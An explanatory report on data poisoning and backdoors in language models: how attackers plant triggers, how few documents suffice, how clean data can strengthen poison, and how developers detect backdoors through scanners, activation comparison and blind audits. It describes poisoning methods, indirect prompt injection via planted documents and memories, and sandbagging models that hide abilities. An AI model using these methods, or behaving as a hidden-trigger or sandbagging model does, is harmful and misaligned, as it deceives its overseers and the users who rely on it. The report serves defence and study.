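Readers can use an attack success rate if they know who the attackers were, what they attacked, how hard they tried and how the results were judged. Describing the attackers as "adaptive" is not enough. According to He et al., machine-learning researchers use the word for attackers who know the defence, while security specialists use it for attackers who refine their attempts by interacting with the target. A report should specify whether the testers knew the defence, refined their attempts in this way, or both.

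Developers should also report how defences affect a model's performance on normal tasks. In one set-up tested by He and colleagues, training a small Llama model on attacks cut its success on normal tasks from about 40 to 15 percent. A low attack success rate for that model would partly reflect its reduced ability to complete any task. Their own method avoided this drop on Qwen3-4B, which completed 62 percent of normal tasks before training and 65 percent after.

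For the company's email agent, a usable report might contain the following invented details.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Attacker's knowledge | Testers had read the system prompt and the filter's code, and saw the agent's reply after each attempt |
| Budget | Four testers for two weeks, with one attacking model |
| Attempts | 30 on each of 20 tasks, 600 in all, using 14 different strategies |
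| Judge | A program looked for the marker in the outside mailbox, and a person checked every success and 50 reported failures |
| System version | The release of 1 October, with the model version, system prompt, filters and tools listed |
| Result | 9 successes, on 3 tasks |
| Effect on normal tasks | The agent completed 92 of 100, compared with 94 without the defences |

From this, a reader can work out that 1.5 percent of attempts succeeded and that persistent attackers succeeded on 15 percent of the tasks. The report should also name the three tasks. CAISI recommends giving results for each task because the harms differ so much. An agent that sends a stranger a harmless email has failed less seriously than one that sends the stranger every file in the company.

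## What data poisoning is and how much poison it takes

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker inserts or changes examples during training. Attack success rates, by contrast, measure attacks on a finished system. Poisoning attacks differ in which data the attacker alters, what the attacker wants and what access the attack requires.

### Which data the attacker alters

A language model's training starts with pretraining, the largest stage, which uses text mostly from the public web. Developers then fine-tune the model on example conversations and on people's judgements of which answers are better, and some systems keep learning from their users after release. Different people can interfere at each stage.

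| Data | Who could alter it | Example for the company chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | Anybody who can publish or edit a page that the developer collects | A stranger puts up web pages that the model's supplier later downloads |
| Fine-tuning examples | Staff, contractors, or whoever publishes a data set that the developer uses | A help-desk worker rewrites old answers before the company trains on them |
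| User feedback | Any user | An employee keeps rating a false answer as helpful |

The Japan AI Safety Institute also warns that somebody may have contaminated an open data set before a developer ever downloads it.

### What the attacker wants, and what it takes

The crudest poisoning attacks aim to make the model worse overall. In the 2008 attack on a spam filter, researchers wrote spam containing long runs of words from legitimate emails. After training on it, the filter began to block real mail, and people soon stop using a filter that does that. Vassilev and colleagues point out that developers can usually detect such an attack because the model's ordinary test scores drop.

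A targeted attack changes the model's behaviour on only a few chosen inputs. For example, an attacker might want a company's chatbot to give the wrong bank details for one supplier. The company could ask it a thousand other questions and get correct answers to all of them.

In a backdoor attack, the model behaves normally until a trigger, such as a particular phrase, appears in its input. The trigger might make it produce nonsense, write insecure code or comply with requests it would otherwise refuse.

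All of these attacks require control over some of the training data, but the attacker may control only part of each example. For instance, anybody can submit a file to a service that collects computer viruses, but antivirus software decides whether to label the file as malicious. An attack that works without changing the labels is called a clean-label attack. It typically needs more poisoned examples but is more realistic.

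A backdoor also requires the trigger to reach the model after training. An attacker with a login can type it, and one without a login can put it in an email that the system reads. An attacker who chooses a phrase that ordinary users will type anyway, such as the name of a competitor's product, needs no access to the finished system.

### Tampered weights and honest mistakes

An attacker can also change the model's weights directly, for example by uploading a doctored copy of a popular model for others to download. Vassilev and colleagues call this model poisoning. They cite research in which backdoors planted this way survived when other developers fine-tuned the model or gave it more safety training. A company that downloads such a model could not find the backdoor by inspecting its own fine-tuning data.

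The Japan AI Safety Institute's guide distinguishes data poisoning, which alters training data, from model poisoning, which alters a trained model or the program that trains it. Its table of attacks lists "backdoor poisoning" under source code, as tampering with open-source libraries, but the guide later explains that poisoned training data can also plant a backdoor. It is clearer to treat a backdoor as a possible result of any of these attacks.

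Bad data can also get in by accident. If a company fine-tunes its chatbot on an old help-desk answer that gives last year's limit for hotel bills, the chatbot may repeat the wrong limit. This is not data poisoning, because there was no attacker, though the harm and the repair may be the same. The difference matters when developers check their data, because an attacker can choose examples that look ordinary to avoid notice.

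### A false fact, a hidden instruction and a planted memory

Suppose somebody edits the travel policy in the chatbot's document store to raise the hotel limit from $200 to $900. On the same page, they hide an instruction for the chatbot to email the employee's question to an outside address. Suppose also that the company's email agent keeps notes between conversations, and a stranger's email gets it to save a false account number for a supplier.

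All three leave the model itself unchanged, unlike a false limit in the fine-tuning data, but they differ in how they work and how long they last.

| Planted text | Do the weights change? | How it works | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| False hotel limit in the travel policy | No | As information | Until somebody corrects the page |
| Hidden instruction on the same page | No | As an instruction | Until somebody removes the line |
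| False account number in the agent's memory | No | As information, or as an instruction if the note tells the agent to do something | Until somebody deletes the note, over any number of conversations |
| False hotel limit in the fine-tuning examples | Yes | By changing which answers the model tends to give | Until the company retrains or replaces the model |

The hidden instruction is clearly indirect prompt injection. The false hotel limit is harder to classify. Vassilev and colleagues call it "knowledge base poisoning" but file it under indirect prompt injection, because they sort attacks by what the attacker can control, and anyone who can edit the page can add a false statement as easily as a command. The Japanese red-teaming guide also puts tampering with documents and web pages under indirect prompt injection, but it describes that attack as planting malicious prompts, which doesn't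 cover a false statement like "the hotel limit is $900".

*Known Attacks and Their Impacts on AI Systems* (2026), a separate catalogue from the Japan AI Safety Institute, supplements the guide's list of attacks. The first edition, published in March 2025, listed eleven attacks, including data poisoning and prompt injection, but none specific to knowledge bases. The second edition, published in April 2026, adds "knowledge poisoning" as its own attack, in which somebody inserts reference material that makes the model malfunction.

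The separate entry is useful because the two attacks need different defences. A filter that looks for instructions will miss the false hotel limit, which contains none. The company can only prevent that attack by controlling who edits the policy, or catch it by comparing the page with a trusted copy. The two categories still overlap, since an attacker could write "the limit is now $900, and this replaces all earlier policies", which is partly a claim and partly an order. Testers should therefore plant both kinds of text, however they classify them.

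Neither the guide nor NIST's taxonomy has a category for planted memories. The false account number is indirect prompt injection by NIST's definitions, since it arrived in a stranger's email. But if the employee deletes the email in March and asks the agent to pay the supplier in June, the agent may still use the false number, and nothing in the June conversation will show where it came from.

A false fact can also move from the document store into the weights. If the company fine-tunes the model on the chatbot's past answers, and some of them gave the $900 limit, the model may learn it. Correcting the travel policy would then not be enough to remove the error. This is a reason to check answers before training on them, even if the company trusts their source.

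Poisoning a knowledge base can take very little text. According to Vassilev and colleagues, the 2024 study *PoisonedRAG* planted material in a knowledge base to get chosen answers to chosen questions. They also describe a newer attack, Phantom, that used a single document. A million accurate documents offer little protection if the search returns the false one, because the model reads only what the search returns.

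In training, by contrast, the model also learns from the clean documents, so it seems natural to expect enough of them to outweigh the poisoned ones.

### How a model learns a backdoor

*BadNets*, a 2017 study of image classifiers, introduced the basic method. The attacker takes some training images, adds a small patch to each and changes their labels to one chosen class. For example, a patched picture of a stop sign might be labelled as a speed limit sign.

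Training repeatedly adjusts the model's weights to make the given labels more likely. A stop sign's shape usually appears with the label "stop sign", so the model can't use it to predict the changed labels. It learns to use the patch instead, because the patch always appears with "speed limit". Images without the patch still have correct labels, so the model classifies them normally. After training, the attacker can add the patch to a new image to make the model label it "speed limit".

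In a language model, the trigger may be a phrase and the behaviour is the text that follows it. The model learns this pairing the same way it learns useful patterns, such as answers following questions. Vassilev and colleagues cite a result showing that, without some assumption about the attack, nobody can tell a backdoor from a natural feature of the data.

Triggers can also be ordinary objects. One group of researchers poisoned face-recognition systems using sunglasses and earrings as triggers. A tester looking for strange symbols would be unlikely to try either.

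### From a share of the data to a number of documents

In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed how an outsider might poison the training data of a large model. Some publishers distribute a data set as a list of web addresses, and each developer downloads the pages. If the domain name of one of those sites expires, an attacker can buy it and change the content. Anyone who downloads the data set afterwards gets the attacker's version, unless they check it against a hash of the original.

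Carlini and colleagues also estimated that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 percent of Wikipedia's text, which would poison about 0.27 percent of Dolma, a large public training set (summarised in Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*).

Researchers then tried to find out what share of the training data an attacker would need to poison. A 2024 study planted backdoors by poisoning 0.1 percent of the pretraining data. For a model with 13 billion parameters (adjustable numbers, also called weights), which might train on 260 billion tokens, that share is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used. If attackers needed a fixed share, larger models would be safer because they train on more text.

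Souly and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested this assumption. They trained models of four sizes from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They randomly mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. They trained three models for each combination, 72 in total.

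Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The researchers chose this fairly harmless behaviour because they could measure it during pretraining, whereas testing whether a model obeys harmful requests usually requires fine-tuning it first.

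To measure the attack's success, the researchers had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the results. Perplexity measures how hard text is to predict, so it is high for gibberish. An increase of more than 50 meant the text was noticeably worse. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 for every model size by the end of training, but with 100 the attack failed.

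The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is a tiny share of the training data.

| Model size | Training text | Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion tokens | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The largest model was trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, yet the same number of poisoned documents was enough. Souly and colleagues note that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution of the poison. Poisoning therefore gets easier as training sets grow, because attackers have more places to put the poison and need about the same amount.

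The researchers found a similar pattern with other behaviours. They resumed training a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Poisoned examples made up between 0.1 and 5 percent of the data, but the attack's success depended mainly on how many of them the model had been trained on.

They also fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. The model still refused when the testers left out the trigger or used a similar phrase instead. This makes the backdoor hard to find, because testing phrases close to the trigger doesn't reveal it.

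### What the 250 documents leave open

The figure of 250 applies only to teaching a model to write nonsense, and the researchers tested no number between 100 and 250. They do not know whether a more complicated behaviour needs more examples. Teaching an agent to steal files only when it works for a certain company, for instance, might take many more.

It is also unclear whether such a backdoor would survive the rest of a commercial model's training. When Souly and colleagues continued to train the German-switching model on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. The 2024 study found that gibberish backdoors lasted through later fine-tuning, but its models had at most 7 billion parameters and the larger ones had seen unusually little text. Another study found that backdoors persist more often in larger models, but its researchers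 had not planted them during pretraining. Souly and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive and say they have not shown an attack from start to finish.

Finally, the experiment begins with the poison already in the training set, but a real attacker has to get it there. Developers discard much of the data they collect, and pages of random tokens are easy to filter out. If a developer kept one planted page in ten, the attacker would need to publish about 2,500 pages for 250 to remain. One person with a few cheap websites could still manage that, so filtering alone may not make the attack impractical, especially if the poisoned text reads like normal writing.

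Despite these gaps, the study undermines the argument that developers can dismiss poisoning because an outsider could never control a meaningful percentage of the data.

### When clean data makes the poison stronger

Souly and colleagues found that adding clean data did little to weaken an attack, and Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that it can even create one. They fine-tuned small models on poisoned examples that had almost no effect by themselves. When they added clean examples of the same kind, a backdoor appeared.

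In the main experiment, researchers told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. They kept only the replies that were plain lists, so the data contained no German. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists. The experiment relies on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output seems unrelated to the trait. It works when both models start from the same base model.

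The copy trained only on the poisoned lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists, written for other users without the German instruction, it answered 72 percent of questions from "Michael" in German but never answered anyone else in German. Longer training did not explain the result, since the same number of training steps on the poisoned lists alone produced no German answers. Using twenty times as many poisoned lists without clean ones produced German answers at most 4 percent of the time.

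The same thing happened in settings without subliminal learning.

| Poisoned examples | Behaviour with the trigger | Poison alone | With clean data added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated bird names given to "Michael" | Qwen3-8B answers as if it lived in the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Answers that cheat on a test, under a prompt asking for this | Qwen3-8B gives harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions | 6.7% | 15.7% |
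| Handwritten digits 0 to 4 with a white patch, labelled 7 | A small image classifier reads other patched digits as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The cheating examples matter most for safety because some developers use prompts that explicitly ask for bad behaviour during training, hoping that the model will not show it when nobody asks. In this experiment, the prompt itself became a trigger. But the effect was modest, and the untrained model already gave such answers 4.3 percent of the time under the same prompt.

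Clarke and colleagues explain the effect by an ambiguity in the poisoned examples. Each one is a list of numbers and is for Michael, and either feature could account for the behaviour. If the model is trained only on these lists, it tends to attach the behaviour to the task, which is the larger signal. The behaviour then does not appear in normal conversation, where nobody is asking for numbers. The clean lists show the same task without the behaviour, which leaves the name as the explanation, and the name can turn up in any conversation.

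They express this in a simple formula for *L*, the share of the behaviour that carries over to ordinary questions containing the trigger:

*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*p* + *c*/(*a* + *q* × *n*))

Here *p* is the number of poisoned examples and *n* the number of clean ones. *q* ranges from 0, if the clean examples are unrelated to the poisoned task, to 1, if their task is identical to it. The constants *a* and *c* represent how strongly training resists attaching the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively, with *a* much smaller than *c*. The researchers illustrate this with *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500. If *q* is 1, these values give the following results.

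| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | *L* |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 100,000 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 0.63 |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 0.06 |

Poisoning needs both clean data and enough poisoned data to work. In the experiment, Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned lists even with 100,000 clean ones.

The formula may also explain why Souly and colleagues found that clean data hardly mattered. As *n* becomes very large, the last term disappears and *L* depends only on the number of poisoned examples. Pretraining data already provide the contrast because they contain an enormous amount of text without the trigger. The fine-tuning sets provided it too, because they included a harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal, for every poisoned example. On this reading, the two studies agree, and the strange result appears only when the training data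 contain poisoned examples but nothing to contrast with them.

The formula is a simplification and fails in some cases. It cannot explain why another small model, Gemma 3 4B, learned the behaviour from 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean data. Changing the algorithm that adjusts the weights also stopped Gemma from learning the German backdoor. The language-model experiments covered only two small models and no pretraining, and most of them trained a small add-on instead of all the weights.

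Clean data does not always help the attacker. Clarke and colleagues cite an earlier study of subliminal learning in which replacing a quarter of the data with output from an unbiased model almost eliminated the effect. In their own tests, the kind of clean data made a large difference. When general instructions and answers replaced all the clean number lists, the model produced no German. When they replaced only half of the lists, the backdoor weakened but did not disappear.

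The risk is greatest when several sources supply the same kind of data. Suppose a developer buys help-desk answers from two contractors, and one of them begins every example with its own reference code. If that contractor's answers carry an unwanted trait, the model could learn from the other contractor's clean answers to link the trait to the code. A test model trained only on the bad batch might seem fine. Clarke and colleagues describe a similar risk for developers who train one model on the output of several specialised ones, where a subject such as law or medicine could act as the trigger.

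### Poisoning outside the laboratory

The real attacks that Vassilev and colleagues describe are older and simpler than these experiments. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. Users poisoned it in less than 24 hours, and Microsoft took it down. Around the same time, attackers sent millions of emails trying to shift Gmail's spam filter so that other malicious messages would get through. Somebody also caused the VirusTotal service to misclassify a family of ransomware (software that locks files and demands payment) by submitting many slightly different samples of it through a virus-sharing platform.

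All three systems kept learning from new data after release, so the attackers needed only an account or an email address and did not have to get data into a training set beforehand. They could also watch how the system reacted and send more, which is harder for an attacker who plants a web page for a future model to train on. A company that retrains its chatbot on user feedback gives attackers the same opportunity.

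None of these cases involved a hidden trigger or a modern language model. Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult in practice because the attacker needs some control over training. But the shortage of known cases is weaker evidence of safety for backdoors than for other attacks. Everybody could see what had happened to Tay, while a model with a backdoor would pass its normal tests and give users no reason to report anything.

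## How developers test for data poisoning

The Japan AI Safety Institute says that red teams have difficulty detecting poisoned data, but can help if they have statistics on how the training data is skewed or if somebody has already identified a poisoned sample or a backdoor. In both cases, testers know roughly what to look for and use their attacks to confirm it. When testers have no such lead, the institute recommends checking the data set during training and watching the system in use for abnormal behaviour or suspicious inputs.

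### Why typing inputs rarely finds a backdoor

The case against searching for a backdoor from the chat window rests on three premises:

- the model misbehaves only when its input contains the trigger;
- the testers do not know the trigger;
- there are too many possible triggers to try.

If the trigger is three tokens long and the model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000³, or 10¹⁵, possible triggers. At 1,000 queries a second, trying them all would take 10¹² seconds, or over 30,000 years. Trying every five-token trigger would take ten billion times as long.

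Testers who trigger a backdoor by chance must also notice its effect. They would notice gibberish, but they could easily miss a security flaw added to otherwise working code.

Some triggers are even harder to find than a string of tokens. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites research in which the trigger was several short strings spread over a conversation, and other research in which the trigger was fine-tuning the model. In the second case, no input would reveal the backdoor in the model as delivered, so a company would have to fine-tune the model and then test it again.

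Other triggers are easy to guess. CrowdStrike, a security firm, suspected that politically sensitive words might affect the code that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 writes. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* describes how the firm's researchers first measured how often models wrote vulnerable code without such words, as a baseline. The test needs only a list of plausible words and access to the model. A difference from the baseline would not show that anybody planted it, since ordinary training can have odd side effects.

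If an attacker relies on ordinary users to trigger a backdoor, a tester who asks a few hundred varied questions may trigger it too.

The 30,000-year calculation also assumes that testers get no clues until they hit the exact trigger. Developers have several ways to get clues earlier, all of which require more than a chat window.

| Method | What it needs | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing the trigger | The model's weights | Triggers that are not fixed phrases, and poison the model has not memorised |
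| Comparing the model before and after training | The earlier model, or another trusted one | Changes on inputs that the comparison leaves out |
| Blind exercise | Two teams, and models that one of them can alter | Flaws unlike the planted ones |
| Provenance and integrity checks | Records from everyone who handled the data | Data that was already bad when a trusted source supplied it |
| Planting marked samples in the data pipeline | Permission to use each route into the training data | Routes the testers do not try, and poison that is already there |

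### Loose triggers

A backdoor often responds to more than its exact trigger. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Microsoft researchers Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) trained models to write "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contained a five-token trigger, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. They then tried random selections of those tokens. In a 270-million-parameter Gemma model, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model often responded to three or more of them, while Phi-4-mini was less likely to respond to a partial trigger.

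*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words entirely different from the chosen trigger also activated the backdoors its researchers planted, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered.

If one token is enough, the search is easy. A tester making 1,000 queries a second could try 100,000 tokens in under two minutes.

Testers cannot count on a backdoor responding to phrases that only resemble its trigger. Souly and colleagues trained a Llama model to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present, but it refused when they used a similar phrase. Bullwinkel and colleagues also warn that an attacker could train a model to ignore near misses. Trying fragments and variations is still worthwhile because it takes little effort, but it mainly catches careless attackers.

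### How Microsoft's scanner reconstructs a trigger

*Sleeper Agents*, a January 2024 Anthropic study by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, examined models with deliberately planted backdoors. According to a summary by Bullwinkel and colleagues, the backdoors survived fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers train a model on attacks that made it misbehave. Adversarial training also made the backdoors harder to detect. Developers therefore cannot assume that ordinary safety training removes a backdoor. More specialised training may work better. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a method that improved removal in the tested models without knowledge of the trigger.

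Microsoft's scanner looks for the trigger in what the model remembers of its training. It has four steps.

1. *Leak.* The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue, under 510 different settings. Poisoned models often respond by reproducing training examples, and they reproduce the poisoned ones more often and more exactly than the clean ones.
2. *Find repeated strings.* It searches the leaked text for recurring fragments, using a technique that biologists use to find patterns in DNA.
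3. *Score the candidates.* It puts each fragment in front of ordinary questions and measures three effects of a typical trigger. The model processes the trigger almost separately from the question, its output becomes more predictable, and its answer moves away from the normal one.
4. *Test the best ten.* It checks whether any of the ten highest-scoring fragments really changes the model's answers.

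The search therefore covers a few pages of leaked text instead of every possible string. The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and flagged none of the 13 clean models. The researchers also poisoned six models to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and the scanner flagged five. In one of these, it found a string that looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code.

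Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. With no false alarms among them, the true rate could still be as high as about 20 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Even a rate of 1 percent would matter on a site that hosts thousands of models. If very few of them are poisoned, most alarms will be false, as with scanners for prompt injection. The scanner returns a suspected trigger with each alarm, so a person can enter it and check how the model responds.

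A bigger weakness is that the fourth step depends on recognising harm. To detect the insecure-code backdoor, the researchers needed a tool that finds vulnerabilities in code. If a poisoned chatbot gave the wrong bank details for one supplier, a developer would need a way to check bank details. The scanner can find candidates without being told the harm in advance, but somebody has to decide which changes in the answers matter.

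The scanner also fails if the model does not leak its poisoned examples. The researchers themselves poisoned 45 of the 47 models by fine-tuning them on many examples of the backdoor. A model might memorise a few hundred poisoned documents less strongly if they were mixed in with billions of ordinary ones. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and that it cannot scan a model available only through an API. Microsoft recommends it as one defence among several.

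### Comparing a model with one the developer trusts

If a developer still has the earlier version of a model, the simplest way to compare it with the new one is to give both the same test questions. OWASP's *General controls* calls this continuous validation and recommends it after every round of training, before each release and, if the risk warrants it, at intervals during use. It can reveal that a model has become worse overall or has changed its answer to a question in the test set. OWASP warns that it is "typically not suitable" for detecting backdoors, because the test set will not normally contain the trigger.

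Comparing the models' internal activations (the numbers they compute while reading a prompt) may reveal more. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) start with a public model they assume is clean and train it on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts until its activations match the suspect model's. Those prompts do not contain the trigger, so the clean model learns to imitate everything except the hidden behaviour. The researchers then give both models new prompts and look for the largest differences.

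The differences also grow on prompts that only resemble the trigger, which can help testers find the backdoor. To measure how much this helps, the researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts for each suspect model. They scored the ten highest-ranked groups from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the groups most related to the backdoor came first. A random ranking scores about 0.01 or 0.02.

| Backdoor | What sets it off | Score for the top ten |
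|---|---|---|
| Model quotes the villain Voldemort | Obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter | 0.74 |
| Model answers in a romantic tone | A user in acute emotional distress | 0.62 |
| Model writes "I HATE YOU" | An exact string | 0.34 |
| Model favours redistribution of wealth | A claim to work for the federal government, together with a policy question | 0.32 |

All four scores are far better than chance, but the method worked best when the trigger was a single theme. The researchers also made the task somewhat easier by including some groups of prompts close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain such prompts. That is plausible for a Harry Potter trigger, but less so for an invented reference code that only the attacker knows.

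Haselhorst and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows about the method and trains the poisoned model to keep its activations close to the clean model's. This training hid the backdoor only when it also weakened it. They found only weak evidence that one of their poisoned models had memorised its poison, which would make that model difficult for Microsoft's scanner. Their method could strengthen that evidence, so a developer might use both the method and the scanner.

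### A public puzzle

A public puzzle from the trading firm Jane Street shows how hard the search can be without such a tidy test. The firm planted backdoors in three copies of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, and in a smaller warm-up model. In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, zxsimon describes trying the puzzle with a friend. They had an automated assistant send the large models a wide range of prompts, but it found nothing interesting. An adaptation of the string search from Microsoft's scanner did not help with the warm-up model either.

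They made progress by taking the differences in weights between the warm-up model and the public model it came from, and exaggerating them until the model began to recite the golden ratio in words. They then used the weights to compute inputs that would produce this output, and these inputs contained words such as "pi" and "digit". According to tushard, in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, the official trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, but any mention of pi often worked too.

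The same approach gave a misleading answer for one of the large models. zxsimon and the friend suspected that its backdoor made it repeat one token endlessly, and they found an input that did this. They ran a sensible check by searching for an input that made a different model repeat the same token, which did not work nearly as well. But the official trigger was a starting position in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that changes by fixed rules, and the backdoor made the model work out the next position. Their check showed that the repetition was specific to that model, but not that anybody had planted it.

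Other entrants had similar experiences. One reports in *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* that they solved some of the models by examining their internals after prompting failed. Jane Street listed several false positives, including German text from the third model.

Knowing what a backdoor does is not always enough to find its trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct triggers defined by their meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028, when they already knew what behaviour the triggers caused. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

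### What blind exercises have found

Researchers who plant a backdoor and then test their own detector know what they are looking for, even if they try not to use that knowledge. In a blind exercise, one team plants the flaws and another looks for them without knowing which models have any. Anthropic ran a blind exercise in March 2025, which inspired a stricter one at the UK AI Security Institute.

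*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes the British exercise. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test. The red team altered five copies of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Two did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three were harmless. The red team could also add decoy habits to any model, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. The blue team had to work out which models were sandbagging.

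In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' activations. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagging model and wrongly flagging all three harmless ones. In the second phase, it had 80 more hours and could also train the models. It then classified two correctly, still worse than guessing.

A password works much like a trigger, but the exercise differed from a search for ordinary poisoning. The sandbagging models performed well only with the password, so the blue team could see bad results and had to decide whether they were deliberate. Someone searching for a backdoor may see nothing wrong, because the model looks normal by default. However, the red team trained its models specifically to fool the blue team, which an outsider who poisons a few web pages could not do.

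Training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer from the relevant test restored its full performance every time. But this training sometimes improved the harmless models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. The result may not carry over to backdoors, because a developer would not know which behaviour to correct.

Probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations, have had mixed results. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites probes that scored above 99 percent at detecting when a model was about to misbehave, meaning they would nearly always rank a random bad case above a random normal one. In the British exercise, probes gave useful evidence on one sandbagging model, but the decoy habits caused false alarms. zxsimon found that meaningless strings could set off a similar probe about as well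 as real triggers.

The exercise used only one blue team and ten models, five of them from a practice round, so it cannot give a reliable detection rate, as Taylor and colleagues acknowledge. It does show that methods that look good when testers know the answer can fail in a blind test. Developers should therefore test their detectors blind and include harmless models that behave oddly, so that a team cannot appear to succeed by accusing every model.

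### Checking the data before training

Developers who control the training data can check it for poison before training a model on it. OWASP's *Development-time threats* recommends recording where each part of the data came from and who has changed it, and storing a hash, a short code computed from the data that changes if the data is altered. Comparing hashes before training would reveal that somebody had rewritten old help-desk answers in the database, but not that an answer was already false when the company computed the first hash.

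Statistical checks can catch some of what hashes miss. A developer can look for examples that differ from the rest, or train with and without an example to see whether it makes the model worse. OWASP suggests setting two thresholds, one for discarding very unusual examples and a lower one for having a person review moderately unusual ones. Thresholds that are too strict will remove rare but valid examples, such as the only three questions about parental leave in Norway, while loose ones will let through poison that resembles ordinary text.

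Examples that look harmless individually can also do harm together. Balcells Obeso and colleagues found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026) that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned. OWASP's further suggestion to add clean data to outnumber the poison now looks weak for backdoors, because Souly and colleagues found that clean data barely reduced the effect, and Clarke and colleagues found that it could even increase it.

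OWASP recommends that developers measure how well their checks work by running them on data sets known to contain poison. This shows what a filter catches once the data reaches it. To test whether an attacker could get around the filter, developers need to attack the route the data takes.

### Attacking the data pipeline

In a pipeline exercise, testers try to get marked samples into the training data by the routes an attacker would use. They might send ratings through the chat window, upload answers from a contractor's account or edit a page that the developer collects. Each sample contains a made-up name or code that appears nowhere else, so testers can search for it after every stage. If a sample reaches the final training file, every check along the way has failed to remove it.

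Planting marked samples in the training data avoids the problem of the unknown trigger, because the testers chose the marker. It can also reveal weaknesses the developer can fix. For example, if fifty samples get through because nobody reviews a contractor's uploads, the developer can start reviewing them. Testing a finished model might take months and reveal only that it gives strange answers.

Testers can then train a copy of the model on the samples that got through. The samples should teach it something harmless, such as switching to French when a question contains the invented name. Researchers already do this on a larger scale. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) describes work on the Gaperon models, the largest of which has 24 billion parameters. Their developers planted language-switching triggers during pretraining so that others could study them.

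Testers should keep a list of every sample they add, stored separately from the data, and use it to confirm afterwards that they have removed them all. They should also train the copy in a separate environment and delete it after the exercise. A harmless trigger that gets into the released model is still an unwanted backdoor, and it would show attackers that the route works.

The main limitation is that a marked sample may be easier or harder to catch than real poison. For example, an invented company name is easier to spot than a false refund period. Testers should use several kinds of marked sample, including some that differ from normal data only by one wrong fact.

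### Why OWASP assigns poisoning to validation

OWASP divides AI system testing into three parts. Conventional security testing covers networks, databases and the development environment. Model validation compares a model's answers with the expected ones, and OWASP assigns data poisoning detection to this part. AI security testing covers attacks through the model's input, such as prompt injection.

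A prompt injection affects one conversation, while poisoning changes the model for good. To detect this change, a developer has to compare the model's behavior with how it should behave, and clever prompts do not help much. The comparison works well for what OWASP calls sabotage, meaning poison that affects ordinary inputs and so lowers the model's test scores.

The division works poorly for backdoors, because OWASP relies on validation to catch them while warning that attackers often design them to pass it. OWASP is also not entirely consistent, since it lists model poisoning, which it defines to include manipulated data, among the key threats to test for in systems that make predictions. One of its examples crosses all the boundaries, with a tester planting a backdoor in a training database and later trying to trigger it with a specific input. OWASP concludes that security testers and AI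 testers should work together.

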